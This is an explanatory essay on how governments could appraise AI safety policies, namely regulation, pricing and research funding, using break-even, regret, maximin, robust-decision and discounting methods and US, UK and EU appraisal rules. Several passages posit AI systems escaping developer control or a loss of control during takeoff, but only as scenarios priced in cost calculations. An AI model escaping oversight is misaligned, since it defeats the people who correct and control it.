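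*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses software to search for promising sets of measures against three harms of AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, which gives over two billion possible sets, too many to examine by hand.

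The software scores a set in three ways. A language model rewrites short stories about the harm as though the measures were in force, and another step rates how much less severe and widespread the harm seems. The researchers themselves rated each measure's cost from 1 to 3. Surveys supplied the public's support for it. The score is

F = α·M − β·C + γ·D

where M is the fall in perceived harm, C the total cost rating, D the average public support, and α, β and γ the weights that the user chooses. A genetic algorithm starts with random sets, combines the high-scoring ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats the process until it stops finding improvements.

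The weights largely determine how many measures the software chooses. With equal weights it chose one or two, and when only harm counted it chose 11 on average. But three measures lowered perceived severity by 1.67 points on a five-point scale, and 11 lowered it by only 1.76. This fits with later measures adding less, though the scale also leaves little room for further improvement.

The preference for small sets also comes partly from the formula. Costs add up with every measure, while public support is an average, so adding even a popular measure lowers D if it is slightly less popular than those already in the set. The score has no natural zero, because the software measures each part relative to random sets, so it can rank packages but cannot show whether the best one is better than doing nothing.

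The ratings measure perceived harm and do not forecast actual harm. The language model's severity ratings followed the average human rating fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), but in an earlier set of ratings individual people hardly agreed with one another. Barnett and colleagues describe the method as a starting point for deliberation and recommend that policymakers measure effects by other means. A government could use such a search to draw up a shortlist, then estimate the costs and effects of those options in money, though it does not need a search if it has only three instruments to compare.

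Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score the text of AI policies instead. Their software compares each passage with descriptions of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They built it using 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts, then tested it on another 883 documents. The scores show which subjects a policy emphasises. They don't measure whether the policy would work, or its costs and benefits.

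The software also cannot tell a requirement from an exemption, so a clause excusing companies from testing could raise a law's score for testing. One of the experts warned that provisions can weaken one another, and that a scoring system with many items may encourage governments to intervene too much. This is a serious problem for comparing packages with single instruments, because a law that covers more subjects tends to score higher even if its extra provisions are useless.

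General-purpose language models gave less consistent results on the same task. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Carvão and colleagues' software gave competition 50 points out of 100 and industrial policy 39, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave them 100 and 2.5. Neither set of scores estimates the law's effects. Text scoring is most useful for setting the baseline, where it can help an analyst find existing laws that contain a similar rule.

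### Has anyone made the full comparison?

A full appraisal would score regulation, pricing and research funding for AI safety in one model, separately and together. A limited search of preprints in late 2026 found no published work that does this, though such an appraisal may exist elsewhere, for example inside a government. The closest studies each cover part of the comparison.

| Study | Regulation | Pricing | Research funding | What is missing for a full comparison |
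|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Testing and approval | Taxes on harm | None | Research |
| Jones | None | None | Spending to reduce extinction risk | Rules and prices |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | Price of computing power | Subsidies to developers | Rules |
| Gan | Limits on development and minimum safety research | None | Only research that developers must do | Prices, and a money value for risk |
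| Tsoy | Minimum safety levels | Fines for accidents | Subsidies for safety training | Catastrophic risk |
| Pinter | Verification, paid for by companies | Charge on AI capacity | None | Research, and estimates for a real policy |
| Barnett and colleagues | Measures against media harms | No estimate in money | No estimate in money | Catastrophic risk, and net benefits |

Tsoy's model covers the widest range of instruments, but only for everyday chatbot mistakes. An analyst could not extend the comparison to catastrophes by taking one number from each study, because the studies consider different risks. Jones's main case is a 1% chance of extinction, while Gan's is a 75% chance of losing control of AI during a rapid takeoff. A 10% cut in one is not equivalent to a 10% cut in the other, and research that reduces one may not reduce the other. For a full comparison, an analyst would have to define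 one catastrophe and one period, then ask the same experts how much each of the eight options would reduce the probability of that catastrophe.

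## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Experts may never agree on the probabilities. If some put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and others at 5%, an average would hide that the best policy at 0.1% is different from the best policy at 5%. A government can still compare its options with methods that need less agreement, but some of these methods favour packages much more than others do.

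### Break-even probabilities

Break-even analysis reverses the usual calculation. Instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe, the analyst works out how high it must be for a policy to pay for itself:

p* = K/(L·r)

A policy breaks even when the probability of a catastrophe without it is K/(rL), where K is the policy's cost, L is the loss from a catastrophe and r is the share of the risk that the policy removes. In the worked example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The package of testing, a charge on risky releases and research costs $45 billion and removes 42.6% of the risk, so it breaks even at a probability of 1.06%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 10% can still agree that the package is better than doing nothing, because both figures are above 1.06%.

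To compare the package with a smaller option, the analyst divides the extra cost by the extra benefit:

p* = (K₁ − K₂)/[L·(r₁ − r₂)]

The package beats testing alone only if the chance is above 1.42%. It beats testing plus the charge only above 1.57%, where it also beats every other combination.

| Chance of catastrophe | Best of the eight options |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80% | Do nothing |
| 0.80% to 1.33% | Testing |
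| 1.33% to 1.57% | Testing and the charge |
| Above 1.57% | All three |

At a probability of 1.2%, for example, the package would gain $6 billion, but testing alone would gain $10 billion. Comparing the package only with doing nothing can also obscure the fact that part of it is useless. If the charge adds nothing once testing is compulsory, the package still breaks even at 1.38%, even though dropping the charge would save $15 billion at any probability.

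The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If L were $80 quadrillion, the loss from extinction implied by standard values per life, all three instruments would be worth adopting at a probability of 1 in 510,000. Almost any measure would pass such a test, so the test would no longer help a government choose.

An analyst who is more confident about the probability can work out how effective the policy has to be. At a 2% chance, the package must remove at least 22.5% of the risk, and research, added last, must remove at least 7.8% of the risk that the other two leave. But evidence on effectiveness is weak too. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to rate 11 categories of measures over three rounds, and the experts expressed only limited optimism. They gave their ratings in early 2025,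 before the first American audit law and the 2026 incidents.

### RAND's two break-even studies

The American research institute RAND has applied this reasoning to AI twice. In October 2025, it published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. According to RAND, the study offers a cost-benefit logic for finding "what must be true" for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

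Jackson and Frelinger compared possible AI incidents with past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters. Their scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more (Jackson 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*). Even the largest would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but Jackson argues that enough such incidents could cancel out the benefits of AI. A policy may therefore prevent enough moderate losses to justify its cost, and an analyst who counts only catastrophes could wrongly reject it.

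RAND's second study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment* (March 2026), examines a $10 billion programme of research into making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about it, the study uses break-even analysis to test whether plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs could justify the programme.

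A simple calculation, which ignores discounting, shows what a programme of that size would have to achieve. Any one of these results would be enough:

| Effect of the research | Amount needed to cover $10 billion |
|---|---|
| Preventing incidents that cost $10 million each | 1,000 incidents |
| Preventing incidents that cost $1 billion each | 10 incidents |
| Making a $10 trillion catastrophe less likely | 0.1 percentage points |
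| Making extinction less likely, counting only American lives at $10 million each | 1 in 340,000 |
| Raising the benefits of AI, if they are worth $1 trillion a year | 1% for one year |

The programme could also pay for itself through a combination of results, such as preventing five $1 billion incidents and raising AI's benefits by 0.5% for a year. The programme is small compared with the $310 billion a year or more that Jones's estimate implies, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026).

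A low target is not evidence that the research will reach it, and nobody could measure a change as small as 1 in 340,000 afterwards. Passing the test also doesn't show that the programme is the best use of $10 billion, since a testing rule with the same budget might prevent more harm.

### Choosing the smallest regret

Officials using break-even analysis must still judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The minimax regret rule doesn't require that judgment. An option's regret in a given scenario is the difference between what it yields and what the best option for that scenario would yield. The analyst lists the scenarios, finds each option's largest regret, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

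The next table applies the rule to the worked example with three possible chances of catastrophe. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Option | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5.0 | 168.1 | 168.1 |
| Testing | 17.5 | 0 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Testing and the charge | 31.4 | 3.8 | 21.9 | 31.4 |
| Testing and research | 26.8 | 2.5 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
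| All three | 40.7 | 7.4 | 0 | 40.7 |

If the government is choosing only among doing nothing, testing and the full package, the package's largest regret, $40.7 billion, is the lowest. Once pairs are allowed, testing plus the charge has the lowest, at $31.4 billion. This pair is not the best option in any of the three scenarios, but it is never very far from the best. The three options missing from the table (the charge, research, and the two together) each have a largest regret above $75 billion.

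The rule does not need probabilities for the scenarios, but its result depends on which scenarios are listed, much as it would depend on probabilities. Testing alone would win if the highest chance on the list were 2% instead of 5%, and the full package would win if it were 10%. An adviser who wanted a package could therefore get that result by adding an alarming enough scenario.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose the government is comparing doing nothing, testing and the full package, and then adds a subsidy for faster AI adoption. The subsidy would gain $30 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but would lose so much if it is 5% that its largest regret rules it out. It still raises the best result at 0.1% by $30 billion, which raises the regret of every other option at that probability by the same amount. The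 package's largest regret rises to $70.7 billion while testing's stays at $63.1 billion, so testing now beats the package even though the costs and benefits of both are unchanged.

Policy writers also use "low-regret" in a looser sense. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply five criteria to measures that would prepare the United States for AI systems that automate AI research:

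- A measure should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

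The third criterion limits regret if the danger turns out to be small, but not if the danger is large and the measures are too weak. For most options in the table, regret is larger in the second case. The criteria also apply to each measure separately, so 23 measures costing $2 billion each could all count as cheap while the package costs $46 billion, slightly more than the three instruments in the worked example.

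### Planning for the worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024) recommends it for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He argues that when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, governments should regulate now rather than wait for better numbers. He cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as cases where policymakers acted on risks they could estimate only roughly.

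Tokson responds to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which argues that the state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. He also rejects the newsletter's view that history offers no guide to extinction by AI. An analyst can separately estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then wipes us out, and multiply the three. For the last of these chances, Tokson looks to species that humans or invasive animals have driven extinct.

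Splitting the problem into steps makes the assumptions easier to inspect but does not remove the disagreement. If experts' answers for each of three steps ranged from 10% to 90%, the product would range from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The survey figures that Jones cites support this for only one wording of the question. Under another wording, the median was 5%.

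Lawyers make a related argument from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this principle and the right to life already oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, though they accept that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed. Even if they are right, a government would still have to decide whether to adopt one instrument or three.

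Maximin can give opposite answers depending on what the analyst measures. In the worked example, every policy's net benefit is lowest when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, because the government pays for protection it hardly needs. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero in every scenario, so maximin selects it. Tokson's argument requires a different measure, the total expected cost to society, which is the policy's cost plus the expected harm that remains. The worst scenario is then a 5% chance of catastrophe, where doing nothing costs $500 billion, testing $395 billion and the full package $332 billion, so maximin selects the package. Both calculations use the same figures, but the first subtracts the harm that would occur without a policy and the second includes it.

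Maximin again selects doing nothing if the worst case means the worst outcome that could actually occur. No instrument removes the whole risk, so a catastrophe can still occur under every option. The worst outcome is a loss of $10 trillion if nothing is done, and the same loss plus $45 billion under the package. Maximin supports regulation only if the analyst compares expected costs under the least favourable probability, as Hill did for taxes and permits.

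In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because ignoring probabilities is likely to make people worse off. He thinks it can be attractive when regulators cannot assign probabilities to disastrous outcomes, but warns that the case is harder when precautions are very expensive or would prevent very large gains. Both conditions apply to AI. Regulation also has a catastrophic worst case if it delays an AI system that would have helped to stop a pandemic. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, but weighing the two requires some judgement about how likely each is.

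### Testing options against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding a policy that performs acceptably under many different assumptions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The analyst simulates a policy in many possible futures, often thousands, and identifies what the futures in which it fails have in common. The analyst then changes the policy to deal with that weakness and repeats the test.

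A small version can combine the three probabilities in the worked example with three assumptions about how the instruments interact, giving nine futures. The instruments' effects may be independent, the charge may add nothing once testing is compulsory, or research may increase the cut achieved by testing to 40%. Suppose the government accepts a regret of up to $30 billion.

| Option | Largest regret if effects are independent | Largest regret in all nine futures | Futures with acceptable regret |
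|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $168.1 billion | $225.5 billion | 6 |
| Testing | $63.1 billion | $120.5 billion | 7 |
| Testing and the charge | $31.4 billion | $79.3 billion | 4 |
| Testing and research | $35.6 billion | $35.6 billion | 8 |
| All three | $40.7 billion | $41.8 billion | 6 |

Testing plus the charge was the best choice when only the probability was uncertain, but it does badly here because the charge may be useless and research may be unusually valuable. Testing plus research fails in only one future, where the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the charge would have added real protection. The government could address this by adopting testing and research now and preparing the charge in case evidence of higher risk appears.

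The result depends on how much regret the government will accept. If the limit were only $20 billion, testing plus research would be acceptable in four futures, while testing alone, the full package and doing nothing would each be acceptable in six. The simulations also cover only the uncertainties the analyst thought to include.

Some proposals for AI have a similar aim but don't use such tests. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures that would help the United States avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its later options open. Jackson argues similarly for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents. In the simple model, testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe, while resilience reduces the loss. Resilience still helps if tests miss a dangerous AI model,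 so it is a useful second instrument when nobody knows how well testing works.

### The value of waiting to learn

A government can also postpone part of the decision. Suppose it considers a 0.1% and a 5% chance of catastrophe equally likely, and will learn after a year which is correct. Suppose also that a tenth of the risk falls in that first year, and that the government cannot recover any money it commits.

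Adopting the full package immediately has an expected net benefit of $63.7 billion. Waiting, and adopting it only after learning that the chance is 5%, raises the expected net benefit to $73.4 billion because it saves $45 billion whenever the danger turns out to be small. Waiting is no longer the better choice if more than about 19% of the risk falls in the first year.

The calculation changes if the government can learn about the danger only by making developers test their models, because it then learns nothing by waiting. Adopting testing first, and the other two instruments only if the results are alarming, is worth $70.9 billion, which is $7.2 billion more than adopting all three at once.

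Joshua Gans uses similar reasoning in his 2024 paper *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* to argue for adopting AI faster when people learn by using it and can reverse the decision. His argument applies to fraud by chatbots but not to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, because people may see the harm too late to undo it.

The case for adopting a policy early is also stronger if it can be reversed. If the package's costs were spread evenly over ten years and the government could repeal it after the first year, adopting the whole package immediately would be worth $82.0 billion, compared with $75.7 billion for waiting. A reporting duty is easy to repeal, but cancelling a research programme may lose staff who are hard to replace.

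In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a developer that learns about harms privately and a regulator that does not know what or how the developer will learn. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result however the developer learns, which applies maximin to learning instead of to the probability of disaster. That policy is a hard limit on development, with no extra tax below it. Without the tax, the developer responds fully to whatever it discovers. The limit protects society from a developer that keeps finding slightly more encouraging evidence and so never stops developing. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as its own evidence changes. For instance, it might cap the computing power used to train a model and raise the cap after reliable tests of the previous generation.

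This result favours a single well-designed rule over a rule combined with a tax. But the adaptive limit can work only as well as the regulator's evidence allows, so it may still need to be combined with testing, reporting or research.

Some recommendations from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, are meant to preserve such choices. The institute wants the United States and China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify each other's AI activities. Both steps would make a later slowdown possible and would cost little compared with the slowdown itself. But the value of this option is easy to overstate, because preparation is worth something only if governments would use it.

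### When the largest disasters dominate

All the calculations so far put a limit on the loss, such as the $10 trillion in the worked example. Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* describes what can happen without one. Its "dismal theorem" applies when the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size grows, which statisticians call a fat tail, and an extra dollar becomes extremely valuable as people approach having nothing. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when scientists estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data.

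Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that people's consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1-in-1,000,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on without end. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

c^(−η)

where c is consumption relative to today and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much at a tenth of today's consumption, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth and 1,000,000 times as much at a thousandth. Multiplied by its probability, each disaster adds exactly $1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. As the list never ends, the total is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption later.

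William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in his 2011 article *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough and the aversion to risk strong enough. The total is finite if the value of an extra dollar stops rising once consumption falls to some very low level, or if the probability of the worst disasters falls off more quickly. He also found it implausible that people would pay unlimited sums to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, since societies don't do so for other remote dangers such as asteroids.

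In the example, a future dollar is worth about $4 if the list stops at a thousandth of today's consumption, and about $6 if it stops two steps later. Stopping the list makes the value finite, but the value depends on where the analyst stops, which no data can settle. Weitzman recognised that the result depends on such a bound, which is in effect a value for civilisation as a whole.

The theorem is a good reason to include rare disasters in an appraisal of AI policy, but it doesn't help in choosing between instruments. A policy that halves the probability of every disaster on the endless list still leaves an infinite expected loss, and so does one that cuts it by only a tenth. To rank the policies, the analyst has to cap the loss, and should report how the ranking changes with the cap.

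### Harms that nobody has listed

No method can weigh a disaster that has been left out of the analysis. In *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, Daniel Carpenter, Carson Ezell and colleagues warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones. To address this, they propose a repeated process in which one group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters then estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary of the resulting range of losses.

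In its simplest form, the expected yearly loss is

E = Σ fᵢ·mᵢ

where fᵢ is the expected number of events of type i in a year and mᵢ the average damage from one. Suppose analysts start with two types. One has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $500 billion, and the other a 0.1% chance and would cost $5 trillion, so each adds $5 billion a year. If the writers think of a third type with a 0.2% chance and $2 trillion of damage, the expected loss rises from $10 billion to $14 billion a year.

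Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the story writers independent of the underwriters. This is sensible, because people tend to find a vivid story more convincing even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to explain causes and possible remedies, which would help an analyst see which instrument could have stopped the disaster, and when.

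Adding scenarios can strengthen the case for a package. Suppose analysts first consider only criminals misusing a released model, with an expected loss of $100 billion. Testing before release costs $20 billion and prevents half of that loss. Monitoring inside companies costs $10 billion and does nothing about this threat, so testing alone is best. The analysts then add a scenario in which a model escapes during internal use, with an expected loss of $40 billion. If monitoring would prevent half of that loss, adding it to testing brings a further net benefit of $10 billion.

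Scenario writers can always imagine another disaster, so if they look only for harms from AI, they will keep finding reasons for more regulation. They should also write scenarios in which policies fail or cause harm, such as one in which an audit agency leaks the designs of a dangerous model. Jackson describes four futures between extreme abundance and human extinction, all with large benefits from AI but with different amounts of damage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Writers who concentrate on extinction could miss these intermediate futures, where ordinary safety measures and faster recovery may do the most good.

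### Which methods favour packages

In the worked example, a policy costs the same however dangerous AI is, but its benefit grows with the danger. Each added instrument also has less risk left to remove. The full package is therefore best only when the chance of catastrophe is fairly high, and methods that concentrate on the most dangerous scenarios tend to lead to it. Maximin does when it is applied to total expected cost. Minimax regret also gives some weight to wasted spending, so it often leads to a smaller package. Waiting favours introducing the instruments in sequence, starting with the one that produces information.

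A package has a different advantage when officials know roughly how likely a catastrophe is but not which instruments will work. If the chance in the worked example is 2% and any one of the three instruments might be useless, testing alone would lose $20 billion in its worst case, and every pair would lose at least $5 billion. The full package would still gain $2 billion if testing failed, because the charge and research would together remove 23.5% of the risk. Even maximin measured by net benefit, which led to doing nothing when the probability was unknown, would lead to the package here.

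That result holds only if the chance of catastrophe is at least about 1.9% and the instruments fail for different reasons. If developers can hide a model's dangers from the testers, they can probably also hide them from the officials who set the charge, so the second instrument gives much less protection than calculated.

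## How governments treat benefits they cannot count

Government analysts have to follow official guidance on appraisal, so they cannot choose freely among these methods. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, they put a money value on each effect where they can, count it in other units where they can't, and describe the rest in words. The three systems differ in how those descriptions can affect the decision.

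### What the guidance requires

American agencies follow Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. When analysts cannot put a money value on an important benefit, they should do a break-even analysis. If the probabilities of the possible outcomes are unknown, an agency may present several scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

OMB replaced the 2003 text of Circular A-4 in November 2023. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* reports that the revision lowered the discount rate to 2% and explained when agencies can count effects outside the United States. President Trump later revoked the executive order behind the revision, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. Another order in January 2025 directed OMB to reinstate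 the 2003 text, with its rates of 3% and 7%. Avoiding $1 billion of harm thirty years from now is worth $552 million today at 2%, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%. The reversal therefore matters most for policies whose benefits come late, such as safety research.

British officials use HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which is mandatory for significant public spending and also applies to regulation. If the main benefits have no money value, officials can compare what each option costs to achieve a given result. They can also calculate a "switching value", which is how much an uncounted benefit would have to be worth for the policy to break even, and explain whether it is likely to be worth that much. They must not reject a policy just because its countable benefits are smaller than its costs. The guidance warns that ordinary confidence intervals often miss rare, extreme events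 such as pandemics, but asks officials only to consider such risks "proportionately".

Two of the Green Book's defaults can make AI safety measures look less valuable. The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years, so an appraisal leaves out the benefit of preventing a disaster in year 12 unless officials agree a longer period with the Treasury. Appraisals also normally count only effects on UK residents, who would make up less than 1% of the deaths if a catastrophe killed everyone in the world.

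Under the European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines of 2021, officials compare options by effectiveness, efficiency and how well they fit with other policies. Officials can use multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option on several measures. The Green Book advises against simple weighting and scoring because the method has no objective basis, but it accepts a more structured version.

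| | US Circular A-4 (2003 text) | UK Green Book (2026) | EU Better Regulation guidelines (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits without a money value | Break-even analysis | Switching values or cost-effectiveness analysis | Cost-effectiveness or multi-criteria analysis |
| Catastrophic risk | Scenarios, with or without odds | Tail risks considered proportionately, plus an allowance in the discount rate | Risk assessment and the precautionary principle |
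| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 3.5%, falling after 30 years; 1.5% for health and life | 3% |
| Packages | Each provision assessed with and without | Value of the whole, compared with a minimum option | Several measures can form one option |

Circular A-4 has the most useful rule for packages. When a regulation has several distinct provisions that affect one another, the agency should calculate net benefits with and without each one. If there are too many combinations to test, it can focus on the most important or doubtful provisions.

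The Green Book instead tells officials not to divide a package's benefits among parts that are useful only together. For example, a railway needs stations, track and signals, so officials should not try to give the signals a share of the railway's benefits. This avoids arbitrary divisions of the credit, but it could also leave an unnecessary part in the package. The Green Book partly deals with this by requiring a "do minimum" option that only just achieves the policy's objectives. Officials can compare more ambitious versions with it to see whether they are worth their extra cost.

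However, an option that does not meet the objectives cannot reach the shortlist. If a minister's objectives are to test dangerous models and fund safety research, a testing rule alone fails at the start, and officials never learn whether it would have delivered most of the benefit.

### Catastrophe in the discount rate

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) derives the British rate from the formula

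r = δ + L + μg

where δ is society's impatience (0.5%), L an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk (1%), g the expected growth of consumption per person (2%) and μ how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer (1). Together they give 3.5%. For effects on health and life, officials leave out the last term, μg, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise.

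The allowance for catastrophe makes sense for a bridge, which a disaster might destroy before it has repaid its cost, but less sense for protective policies, which are most valuable when disaster strikes. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a standard rate of 3% but only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe systemic risks. Its examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks.

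Suppose a measure costs £800 million today and prevents an expected loss of £1 billion in ten years. The benefit is worth £709 million today at a discount rate of 3.5%, £744 million at 3% and £862 million at 1.5%, so the measure is worthwhile only at the lowest rate. A rule against AI catastrophes could plausibly qualify for that rate, but a rule against bad advice from chatbots probably would not, so a package containing both would need two rates.

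Freeman and Groom would allow the lower rate only with the Treasury's consent. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, welcomes the idea but notes that it is still difficult to develop practical and consistent ways to value resilience (*Shaping the future under uncertainty*, 2026). The proposed rates are recommendations, not Treasury policy, and the Treasury has published a formal response alongside the review (HM Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*).

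### The European AI Act

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It compared five options:

- Option 1: a voluntary labelling scheme.
- Option 2: separate rules for particular sectors or problems.
- Option 3: binding rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing.
- Option 3+: the same binding rules, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.
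- Option 4: binding rules for all AI systems.

The Commission chose option 3+, the package. It estimated that complying with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The assessment described the main benefits (greater safety, better protection of fundamental rights and more public trust) but did not estimate their total value in euros.

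A break-even calculation can show how much harm the rules would have to prevent to justify their cost. Using the middle of each range, one system in use for five years would cost about €44,000 in compliance, checks and oversight. If one system in 100 would otherwise cause €5 million of harm, the expected harm is €50,000 per system, and the rules would have to prevent almost 90% of it. If one in 20 would cause that much harm, preventing 18% would be enough. The case for the rules depended on how often high-risk systems cause serious harm and how much of it the rules would prevent.

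The Commission instead compared the options on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality. Binding rules for all systems would have imposed costs on many products that posed little risk, while a voluntary label would have left dangerous systems without binding requirements. These are reasonable arguments for option 3 over options 1 and 4. The case for option 3+ over option 3 is weaker, because the Commission did not measure what the codes would add. Because the codes were voluntary, they were unlikely to cost much but might change little.

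The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion in December 2020. It approved a revised version in March 2021.

Critics mostly attacked the cost estimates. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also estimated that a small company with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000.

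Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the Commission's supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Their study had put the full cost of meeting the requirements at about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the system's value. They said this figure applied only to high-risk systems, about a tenth of the total, and only if the company was doing none of the required work already. The high figure for small companies came mainly from the €193,000 to €330,000 cost of setting up a quality management system, which many companies already had.

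The reply is persuasive because Mueller applied costs for some systems to AI investment generally. But the Commission's lower figure depended on its baseline, meaning how much of the required work companies were already doing. Neither side estimated the benefits in money, so even a perfect cost figure would not have shown whether the Act was worthwhile.

The assessment also came before the rules that matter most for frontier AI. The Commission's proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, so the European Union adopted them without an official estimate of their costs and benefits.

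In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that delayed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified others, and legislators adopted a version in 2026. A staff working document accompanied the proposal instead of a full impact assessment. The Commission estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The appraisal added estimates of what companies would save but no comparable estimate of the protection people would lose during the delay. Leaving out the safety benefits, which had made the Act look less valuable than it might be in 2021, now made delaying it look less harmful.

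### California's automated decision rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency faced a similar problem with rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses use for decisions such as hiring and lending. In its first assessment, the agency estimated that these rules, together with rules requiring cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year.

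According to the news site CalMatters, the agency first estimated that the automated decision rules alone would cost $834 million in the first year. After the agency narrowed the rules in 2025, the estimate fell 83% to $143 million. Most of that fall came from covering fewer businesses, not from better information about costs, since the agency expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to be exempt. These figures imply that the average cost per remaining business rose by about 70%, probably because the exempted businesses would have had lower costs.

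The agency put a money value on the cybercrime that the audits would prevent, but not on fairer decisions or greater privacy. If analysts judged the package by its total, the benefits of the audits could hide a loss from the decision rules. If they judged the decision rules separately, the rules would appear to have costs and almost no benefits. Neither comparison would show how much protection people lost when the agency exempted 90% of the businesses.

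### Farber's objection

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues that treating an unquantified catastrophe as an afterthought can seriously skew an appraisal. An official who compares a precise cost with a vague paragraph about disaster may in effect value the disaster at zero, even though a remote catastrophe may matter much more than all the quantified effects. Farber criticises the 2003 circular, which is now back in use, for recommending scenarios without explaining how to construct them or what to do with the results.

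The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, published Farber's proposals for changing the circular. Under these proposals, agencies would discuss uncertain outcomes using a framework from American rules on environmental impact statements. Those rules required agencies to say what information was missing, why it mattered and what credible evidence existed. Agencies also had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but not pure conjecture. The White House withdrew the rules in 2025, but OMB could still copy their wording.

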